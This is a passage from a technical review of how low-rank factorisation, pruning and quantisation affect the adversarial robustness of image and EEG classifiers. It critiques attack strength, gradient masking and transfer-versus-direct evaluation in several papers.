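| | Low-rank | 86.7% | 96.4% | 62.5% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| | RobustDLRT | 87.9% | 96.4% | 69.9% | 84.2% | 40.8% |

Training with the penalty gave better results than plain low-rank training in every column under attack. The comparison with full networks was mixed. RobustDLRT beat the full vision transformer on CIFAR-10 but scored almost 20 points lower than it on UCM under the FGSM variant.

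### How strong the newer tests are

Two of the attacks take several steps, which improves on the CondLR tests, but they don't replace standard PGD or AutoAttack, and the paper reports neither of those. The FGSM variant is weaker than its budget suggests because it divides the gradient by its largest entry instead of taking the sign of each entry. As a result, only the pixel value with the steepest slope moves by the full ε, and most move much less.

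The Mixup result of 81.3% overstates VGG16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is at most about 33% at the Mixup budget of 0.75. The FGSM variant reduced accuracy to 32.8% with perturbations of size 0.3 and the same penalty strength. Both attacks limit the change to each pixel value, so those perturbations also lie within the Mixup budget, and Mixup missed adversarial examples that a single step had found. Accuracy under Mixup also fell only from 87.6% to 81.3% as the budget grew thirtyfold from 0.025, which is a standard warning sign of a weak attack. One cause may be the random blending, whose weights are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so about half the steps barely change the image.

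Schotthöfer and colleagues also chose the penalty strength β separately for each attack. For VGG16 on UCM, the best β was 0.075 against FGSM, 0.2 against Jitter and 0.15 against Mixup. The results in one row of a table can therefore come from different networks, but a defender has to choose one network before knowing the attack.

To compare RobustDLRT with earlier methods, they ran the same kind of FGSM attack as Savostianova and colleagues on VGG16 and CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.006, RobustDLRT kept 54.2% accuracy with 94% of the parameters removed, compared with 47.6% for plain dynamical low-rank training and 53.7% for the full network. They list CondLR at 50.2% with half the parameters removed, but they took the CondLR figures from an earlier paper and used the version with τ = 0.5, which did worse than the one with τ = 0.1. Their own full network scored 7 points higher than the one Savostianova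 and colleagues trained, so differences in training, such as pretraining on ImageNet, may explain as much of RobustDLRT's lead over CondLR as the choice of method. RobustDLRT beat its own full network by only half a point, though at far higher compression than CondLR.

In a transfer test on UCM, RobustDLRT kept 84.8% accuracy against perturbations computed on the ordinary VGG16 with a budget of 1.0. A network trained with plain low-rank training kept 76.0%, even though it was less robust than the ordinary network to direct attacks. Accuracy in the transfer test therefore mainly reflects that a network differs from the one the attacker used.

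The most informative comparison applied the penalty to a full-size VGG16. On UCM, under the FGSM variant at 0.3, the best penalty strength raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 68.0%, compared with 53.3% for RobustDLRT. If the penalty does provide robustness, it works better without compression. In that case, RobustDLRT recovers part of the accuracy lost to low rank, and low rank contributes nothing to the gain.

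### Low-rank adapters

Developers often adapt pretrained networks with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a low-rank matrix to add to them. Schotthöfer and colleagues tested a version that trains all the factors together without keeping $U$ and $V$ orthonormal. At an attack budget of 0.1 on UCM, it kept 73.8% accuracy under direct attack, compared with 78.7% for RobustDLRT, and they concluded that orthonormal factors improve robustness significantly. But the LoRA network was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 88.6% compared with 94.6%. Both networks kept 83% of that accuracy under attack, so the difference may come from the quality of training.

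*Elytra* (2025) trains rank-16 adapters on adversarial images, using 99.7% fewer trainable parameters than its comparison method. With an adapter trained on PGD images, a vision transformer reached 98.95% accuracy on unaltered images and 96.95% on AutoAttack images. Such a small drop would be extraordinary if AutoAttack had targeted the adapted network, but much less surprising if it had targeted the network before adaptation, because the adapter had learned from similar images. In either case, any robustness probably comes from the adversarial training, while the low rank reduces the number of parameters to train.

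### Whether robust networks have low-rank weights

The argument that low rank causes robustness goes back to Langenberg and colleagues, who began with how adversarial training changes weights. They measured the effective rank, the sum of a matrix's singular values divided by its Frobenius norm. It is 10 for a matrix with 100 equal nonzero singular values and 2 for a matrix with four.

They trained a network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, then continued training both on adversarial examples with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The MNIST network's first weight matrix looked like noise before adversarial training. Afterward, it was sparser and had a lower effective rank, with visible repeated patterns. Adversarial training changed the convolutional network's rank only slightly.

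They also offered a theoretical reason why low rank would help. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear score $w\cdot x$ by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. If all the data lie in a subspace, projecting $w$ onto it leaves every score on real data unchanged. The projection also cannot increase $\|w\|_1$ if the projected weights are effectively at least as sparse as the original ones. Without that condition, $\|w\|_1$ can grow. For example, projecting (1, 0) onto a line at 22.5° raises it from 1 to 1.21.

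When Langenberg and colleagues used penalties instead of adversarial training to encourage sparse, low-rank weights, attacks including 20-step PGD succeeded less often. The penalised networks were still less robust than adversarially trained ones. On Fashion-MNIST, those with a nuclear-norm penalty were also less accurate on unaltered images, at 84.0% to 86.2% compared with 86.4%. Langenberg and colleagues concluded that low rank and sparsity do not fully explain why adversarial training works.

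In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) tested how the rank of ResNet-18's weights affects robustness. During the last 15 epochs of training, they either lowered the rank by deleting small singular values or raised the effective rank by capping large ones. They attacked the networks with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Change to the weights | Unaltered | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 8/255 |
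|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94.66% | 31.98% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Lower rank | 94.44% | 31.53% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary | Capped singular values | 93.66% | 22.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | None | 79.37% | 74.27% | 35.38% |
| Adversarial | Lower rank | 78.34% | 73.19% | 33.68% |
| Adversarial | Capped singular values | 80.00% | 74.92% | 35.55% |

Lowering the rank reduced robust accuracy slightly in every case where it was above zero to begin with. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that networks can be robust without low-rank weights and that low-rank weights do not make networks robust.

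The capped networks are also relevant to CondLR and RobustDLRT, because capping the largest singular values brings them closer to the rest. Capping cut accuracy at 1/255 by 10 points in the ordinarily trained network and by 12.5 points in a version without skip connections. The test is inexact because capping leaves the smallest singular values unchanged, and batch normalisation can undo part of its effect on the size of the activations. Still, the full-size VGG16 with the RobustDLRT penalty gained robustness under a one-step attack, while this ResNet-18 lost robustness under a 20-step attack. Running PGD or AutoAttack on the CondLR and RobustDLRT networks would show how much of the difference is due to the attack. Neither method uses rounding or randomness at test time, so the standard attack code should work without modification.

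## Pruned and low-precision networks

Besides using low-rank factors, developers shrink networks to run on phones and cameras by pruning them, which means deleting weights, or quantising them, which means storing their numbers with fewer bits. Both methods can leave accuracy on unaltered images almost unchanged, and it would be useful if they also limited what an attacker could do.

Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in a layer, usually the ones closest to zero. Structured pruning deletes whole filters or neurons. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) removed the filters whose absolute weights had the smallest sums. Developers usually fine-tune a pruned network, training the remaining weights a little longer to recover lost accuracy.

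Quantisation rounds each number to the nearest of a limited set of evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits and a range from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the spacing is

$$s = \frac{\beta-\alpha}{2^b-1}.$$

If a layer's activations range from 0 to 6, quantising them to 8 bits gives steps of 0.024, and quantising them to 3 bits gives steps of 0.86. Post-training quantisation rounds a trained network's values, while quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training.

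How an attacker computes gradients depends on whether the defender rounds the weights or the activations. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) measures the rounding error in a weight matrix by its operator norm and notes that these errors can grow from layer to layer. The weight errors may reduce accuracy, but they are the same for every image, so an attacker who has the rounded weights can compute gradients as usual. Activations are rounded anew for each image, which zeroes the gradients, so the attacker needs BPDA.

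### Attacks borrowed from the original network

If a company compresses a public network and sells it inside a security camera, an attacker can compute perturbations on the public network and try them on the camera. An attacker who buys the camera and extracts its network can attack the compressed version directly, and may then find that the same perturbations fool the company's other products. Whether a transferred attack works is a separate question from whether a direct attack works, and much of the apparent disagreement about compression comes from papers that test only one.

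Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested all three routes on LeNet5, a small MNIST network, and on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.3 million parameters. They pruned each network to various densities, retrained it for at least 300 epochs, and attacked it with DeepFool and iterative versions of the fast gradient method. With moderate pruning, perturbations transferred in both directions between the original and pruned networks. Perturbations from the original network were slightly less effective at the density where accuracy was about to fall. Perturbations from extremely sparse networks had little effect on the original, according to the results section, although the paper's conclusion states the opposite. Few developers would use such sparse networks, because they had lost much of their ordinary accuracy.

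A compressed network gets its weights from the original, so adversarial examples built on the original are more likely to fool it. When Zhao and colleagues used DeepFool on uncompressed networks trained from different starting weights, only 7% of the perturbations transferred between two LeNet5 networks, but 60% transferred between two CIFAR-10 networks.

Quantising both weights and activations to more than 8 bits had almost no effect on any of the attacks. At 4 bits, adversarial examples transferred somewhat less effectively in most cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the clipping of large weights and activations, because their 4-bit format leaves only one bit for the whole-number part. DeepFool was also less effective when they ran it directly on quantised networks, because its steps were often too small to move a value to the next quantisation level. The iterative fast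 gradient sign method still worked well, so DeepFool's failures reflected a limitation of that attack rather than real robustness.

*Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2022) introduces GAP, a pruning method designed to block transfer attacks. GAP computes the gradient $g$ of the loss on adversarial images with respect to each weight and removes the weights with the largest positive $g$, in order to delete whatever makes the network misclassify those images. Ordinary pruning instead removes the weights that matter least. GAP's rule is rough, because deleting a weight $w$ changes the loss by about $-wg$. When $g$ is positive, deletion therefore lowers the loss if $w$ is positive but raises it if $w$ is negative, and GAP treats the two cases alike.

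O'Brien Weiss and colleagues tested GAP on four CIFAR-10 architectures with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. When they applied it across the whole network, the pruned networks resisted perturbations generated on the unpruned ones at every compression ratio from 2 to 32, with accuracy never far below that on unaltered images. Under direct attack, no pruning method kept enough accuracy to count as a defence, as the researchers acknowledge.

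The transfer result is also limited. Pruning weights at random gave high accuracy under transfer at low compression too, so much of the effect may come from making the network different from the one used to craft the attack. The pruning scores and the transfer test both used perturbed training images, so it is unclear how well GAP would do on new ones. The paper also reports a small gain in robustness from 8-bit quantisation, but the gradients for that test came from the full-precision network, so this was also a transfer attack.

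In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues tested pruned networks with perturbations made for the unpruned originals and found that the pruned networks were about as robust as the originals. They conclude that compression does not undermine robustness, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that pruning did not make the networks easier to fool with perturbations made for the originals.

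### Direct and borrowed attacks on the same networks

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured both kinds of attack under matched conditions. They compressed two standard networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, which they used to classify which of four movements a person is imagining, based on electrical recordings of brain activity (EEG). They attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD from five random starting points. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.005 on rescaled signals, so it is not comparable with a pixel budget.

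| Network | Compression | Unaltered signals | Direct PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | None | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| | 30% of weights pruned | 57.47% | 23.06% |
| | 50% of weights pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| | 70% of weights pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% |
| | 8-bit, post-training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| | 8-bit, quantisation-aware | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| ShallowConvNet | None | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| | 50% of weights pruned | 57.47% | 42.12% |
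| | 8-bit, post-training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Compression made almost no difference to the success of direct attacks. The most heavily pruned EEGNet has the highest accuracy under attack in its group and loses the least accuracy, only two points. But it is close to guessing among four classes even without an attack, so ranking these networks by accuracy lost would be misleading.

Attacks transferred less well between the original and compressed networks after pruning than after quantisation. Rehman and Shafique measure transfer by dividing the accuracy drop from an attack made on another network by the drop from an attack made on the target network itself, so a value of 1 means that both attacks do equal damage. Between the full-precision EEGNet and the half-pruned one, the ratio was 0.963 in one direction and 0.928 in the other. For 8-bit post-training quantisation, it was 0.994 and 0.997.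 The loss of transfer after pruning appeared in all nine people whose recordings they used, and on both network designs.

The effect is consistent but small. A ratio of 0.963 means that perturbations from the full network leave the half-pruned one with about 24.9% accuracy instead of 23.6%. The input gradients also changed only slightly. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was 0.998 between the full and 8-bit EEGNet and 0.921 between the full and half-pruned one. Pruning slightly turned the attacker's best direction, but the pruned network was no harder to attack along its own best direction.

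There is little sign of gradient masking here. In a pilot run, average accuracy was the same under 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD, and attacks transferred from other networks were no stronger against the 8-bit networks than direct attacks. The 8-bit tests simulated the rounding in a way that provides gradients, but on a real low-power processor the quantised EEGNet's predictions matched the simulation's for about 98% of inputs. It also took twice as long to run on that processor as the full-precision version, because part of it still ran at full precision.

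### Moderate and extreme sparsity

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) were more optimistic, claiming in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* that pruning improves robustness up to a point and then harms it. They found that sparsity tends to help linear classifiers against ℓ∞ attacks, because it reduces the sum of the weights' absolute values, but not against ℓ2 attacks.

For ReLU networks, they proved an upper bound on sensitivity that falls as random deletion removes more weights. In the proof sketch, the improvement comes from the probability that the deletions leave no active neuron in the last hidden layer, in which case the scores stop responding to small changes in the image and the network is useless. The theorem also keeps the surviving weights fixed, while in practice a developer retrains them and they can grow to compensate.

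The case for moderate sparsity therefore depends on experiments. Guo and colleagues pruned two MNIST and two CIFAR-10 networks up to 16 times, each time removing a third of the remaining weights and retraining. Accuracy under a one-step ℓ∞ attack and the average length of perturbation needed for an ℓ2 attack both rose, then fell, and the ℓ2 measure could start to fall before accuracy on unaltered images did. Sparse activations showed a similar pattern. In a fully connected MNIST network, raising the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer from 45% to 76% increased accuracy under the one-step attack from 28.6% to 39.9%. At 95% inactive, it fell to 21.0%, although accuracy on unaltered images was still 98.0%.

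They also tested two heavily pruned MNIST networks from an earlier paper that two of them had co-written.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy, one-step ℓ∞ attack | Average ℓ2 perturbation needed (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 0% | 26.6% | 1.39 |
| | 98.2% | 38.2% | 1.11 |
| LeNet-5 | 0% | 78.9% | 2.72 |
| | 99.1% | 67.9% | 1.74 |

The finding that extreme pruning reduces robustness is more reliable than the finding that moderate pruning improves it. If an attack finds shorter perturbations for the pruned network, those perturbations exist, though a stronger attack might also find shorter ones for the original. The gains at moderate sparsity are less certain because all the ℓ∞ attacks took a single gradient step. For the first network in the table, the two attacks give opposite results about which version is more robust. The EEG networks, which were tested with an attack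 run to convergence, showed no meaningful gain at 30% or 50% sparsity.

### How rounding can enlarge a perturbation

Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found in *Defensive Quantization* that quantising the activations inside a network amplified small perturbations rather than absorbing them. This seems surprising, because reducing the number of colour levels in the input had looked effective as a defence.

As with JPEG, rounding erases some small changes and enlarges others to a full step. The average size of the change may stay the same, but its Euclidean length grows. If 100 activations each change by 0.086, a tenth of a 3-bit step, and ten of them cross a rounding threshold, the total change is still 8.6, but its length rises from 0.86 to 2.7 because the change is now concentrated in ten activations.

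Lin and colleagues measured the relative distance between the activations of original and attacked images after the first layer of a CIFAR-10 network. Rounding to 3 bits reduced this distance when the perturbation budget was below about 3/255 and increased it above that. Later layers made the problem worse, because perturbations grow as they pass through an ordinary network until they are large enough for rounding to enlarge them.

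Their remedy, defensive quantisation, keeps perturbations small enough for rounding to absorb. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \left\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\right\|^2,$$

which pushes the singular values of each weight matrix towards 1, so that no layer stretches its input much. RobustDLRT penalises unequal singular values in much the same way but lets their common size vary. The table shows accuracy for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with one-step FGSM at 8/255.

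| Training | Images | Full precision | 5-bit activations | 3-bit | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unaltered | 94.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% | 42.0% |
| | FGSM | 39.3% | 30.2% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| With penalty (β = 0.001) | Unaltered | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| | FGSM | 49.1% | 51.8% | 51.3% | 51.3% |

The clearest evidence of harm is in the 5-bit column, where rounding lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 0.1 points on unaltered images and 9.1 points under attack. The penalty removed that loss. Most of the improvement came from the penalty itself, which added 9.8 points at full precision, while rounding added at most 2.7 more.

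Very little of this remained under PGD. At 8/255, ten steps reduced the ordinary network to 1% accuracy and the defended one, with 1-bit activations, to 4%. Under perturbations computed on a separate network, the defended network had 50% accuracy and the ordinary one 64%, which contradicts the paper's claim that the method consistently improves robustness to transferred attacks. When Lin and colleagues combined the method with PGD-based adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 44% to 50%. That gain could be real, but the test was weak because the attack used only ten steps and an identity-like approximation of 1-bit rounding. EMPIR, an ensemble that included low-precision networks, also seemed more robust than it was until someone attacked it more carefully.

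An appendix to the same paper gives an example of masking. An earlier method passes activations through tanh, which flattens out for large inputs, and then rounds them to 2 bits. Lin and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 with this method and compared the network with two others.

| Activations | Direct PGD | Borrowed PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2-bit with tanh | 71.0% | 61.6% |
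| 2-bit with a clipped ReLU | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh version seems to gain 20 points under direct attack, but the transferred attack does more damage, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. The ordinary 2-bit version shows no such sign. It is slightly less robust than the full-precision network but keeps nearly all the robustness it gained from adversarial training, so compression need not undo that training.

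### The capacity that adversarial training needs

Adversarial training is harder for a network than ordinary training because the network has to classify every point within the attack budget around each image correctly. For example, a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates positive points at (−4, 1) and (4, 1) from a negative point at (0, 0), but no straight line separates them when an attacker can move each point within an ℓ∞ budget of 1. The attacker can lower the positive points to (−4, 0.5) and (4, 0.5). Any line that keeps both on the positive side also puts their midpoint, (0, 0.5), on that side, and the attacker can move the negative point there. A boundary that bends around the negative point can separate the classes under attack, but a network needs more parameters to represent it than to represent a straight line.

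O'Brien Weiss and colleagues cite Mądry and co-authors, and a 2019 paper by Ye and co-authors, for the finding that uncompressed networks with more capacity are more robust than smaller ones. If so, training a small network adversarially from scratch is a poor way to make it robust. Training a large network adversarially and then compressing it may work better, provided that representing the robust decision boundary takes fewer weights than learning it.

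On easy data, pruning an adversarially trained network apparently preserves most of its robustness. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, adversarially trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, then pruned and retrained it. Under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 91.2% without pruning, 92.3% with 60% of the weights removed and 89.6% with 80% removed. The retraining matters. When they set 40% of the unpruned network's weights to zero at random and did not retrain, average accuracy under PGD fell to 60%, with a standard deviation of 30 points across five runs.

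The training that follows compression seems to matter more for robustness than the training before it. Thorsteinsson and colleagues compressed ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, then compared three options for the training afterward, measuring accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network before compression | Compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
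|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Structured pruning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary | 8-bit | 0.1% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarially trained | Structured pruning | 35.3% | 3.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 8-bit | 58.1% | 4.0% | 57.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, the standard last step of compression, destroyed the robustness of both adversarially trained networks. A developer testing only on unaltered images would have missed this, because the pruned network's accuracy on those images rose from 75.0% to 89.3%. Three epochs of adversarial fine-tuning instead brought all four networks to about the same level of robustness. Thorsteinsson and colleagues found the same pattern on Fashion-MNIST with a low-rank-style method. They factorised an ordinary network's weights to half their size, and its accuracy under attack was 3.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 75.4% after adversarial fine-tuning.

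The absolute figures are probably too high. A similar network kept 40% to 45% accuracy under AutoAttack after fast forms of adversarial training, so 57% to 60% after three epochs suggests that the attack was not very strong. For one quantised Fashion-MNIST network, the paper lists 84.93% accuracy both with and without an attack, which is either a copying mistake or an attack that had no effect. The larger experiments used AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and gave lower, more plausible accuracies. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet kept 20.0% accuracy after full adversarial training, and an ordinarily trained one kept 20.8% after 8-bit quantisation and adversarial fine-tuning.

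On CIFAR-100, a pruned and adversarially fine-tuned network even outperformed the full adversarially trained one, 11.9% to 3.1%. This gap reflects the full network's poor training more than any benefit of pruning, and the paper acknowledges that its adversarial training on that dataset was suboptimal. The saving in computation is more convincing. Adversarial fine-tuning of a compressed CIFAR-10 network took about 10 minutes, compared with 118 for full adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues found that robustness fell much faster than ordinary accuracy after pruning, even with adversarial fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not restore robustness in every network.

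### Choosing the weights with the attacker in mind

Pruning first and repairing the damage later leaves the choice of weights blind to attacks. Gui, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Trained Model Compression*, put both goals into one problem. They write each weight matrix as $W = UV + C$ and solve

$$\min_{U,V,C}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{l}\|U_l\|_0+\|V_l\|_0+\|C_l\|_0\le k,$$

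where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts non-zero entries and $l$ runs over the layers. The objective is ordinary adversarial training. The constraint lets the network choose its own kind of compression within a total of $k$ numbers. If $U$ is the identity matrix and $C$ is zero, $W$ is simply a pruned matrix $V$. If most columns of $U$ are zero, the product $UV$ has low rank, and $C$ can add a few individual weights that don't fit the low-rank pattern.

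Each training step finds a damaging perturbation, updates the weights against it, and then sets all but the $k$ largest weights in the whole network to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough, which is not possible when a developer prunes once and freezes the zeros.

Gui and colleagues compared the joint method with pruning an ordinary network and with two sequential recipes, in which they trained a network adversarially, compressed it by pruning or low-rank factorisation, and fine-tuned it adversarially. Pruning without adversarial training often kept good accuracy on unaltered images but lost robustness. They report that the joint method gave the best balance between size and accuracy under attack. Their standard attack took 16 steps on MNIST but only three on CIFAR-10 and the two other datasets, and they used the same type of attack in training and testing.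 These tests may be enough to rank similar networks, but they are weak evidence of how robust any of them is.

HYDRA (Sehwag et al., 2020) focuses on choosing which weights to keep. Magnitude pruning removes small weights on the assumption that they matter little, but that assumption may fail under attack even when it holds on ordinary images. According to *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026), HYDRA trains a soft mask over the network's weights to lower the adversarial loss, then uses the mask to determine what to prune.

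He and Chen also learn a mask, but they aim for a different kind of robustness. Their method, C-SAM, builds on sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. C-SAM shifts the mask instead, adding random noise to its values during training and penalising the network if two noisy masks lead to different predictions. Another penalty discourages predictions from changing when the image changes in a natural way, for example when a face smiles more.

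C-SAM provides what the paper calls certified robustness, but this guarantee is weaker than the one randomised smoothing gives. The test draws random versions of an image and certifies that the prediction stays correct for at least 99.9% of them. For example, if the strength of a smile varies from 0 to 1, the network can fail on values that make up 0.001 of that range and still pass. Random variation will seldom produce those values, but an attacker who controls the strength would choose them. The test also uses natural changes, or image corruptions for CIFAR-10, rather than arbitrary pixel perturbations within an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget.

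With the larger of two sets of extra training images, a half-pruned C-SAM network scored 82% by this measure on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. An unpruned ordinary network scored 86%, a half-pruned HYDRA network 64%, and an unpruned network with adversarial training 1%. Adversarial training is the best available defence against pixel perturbations chosen by an attacker, so a measure that ranks it last cannot replace a test against such attacks.
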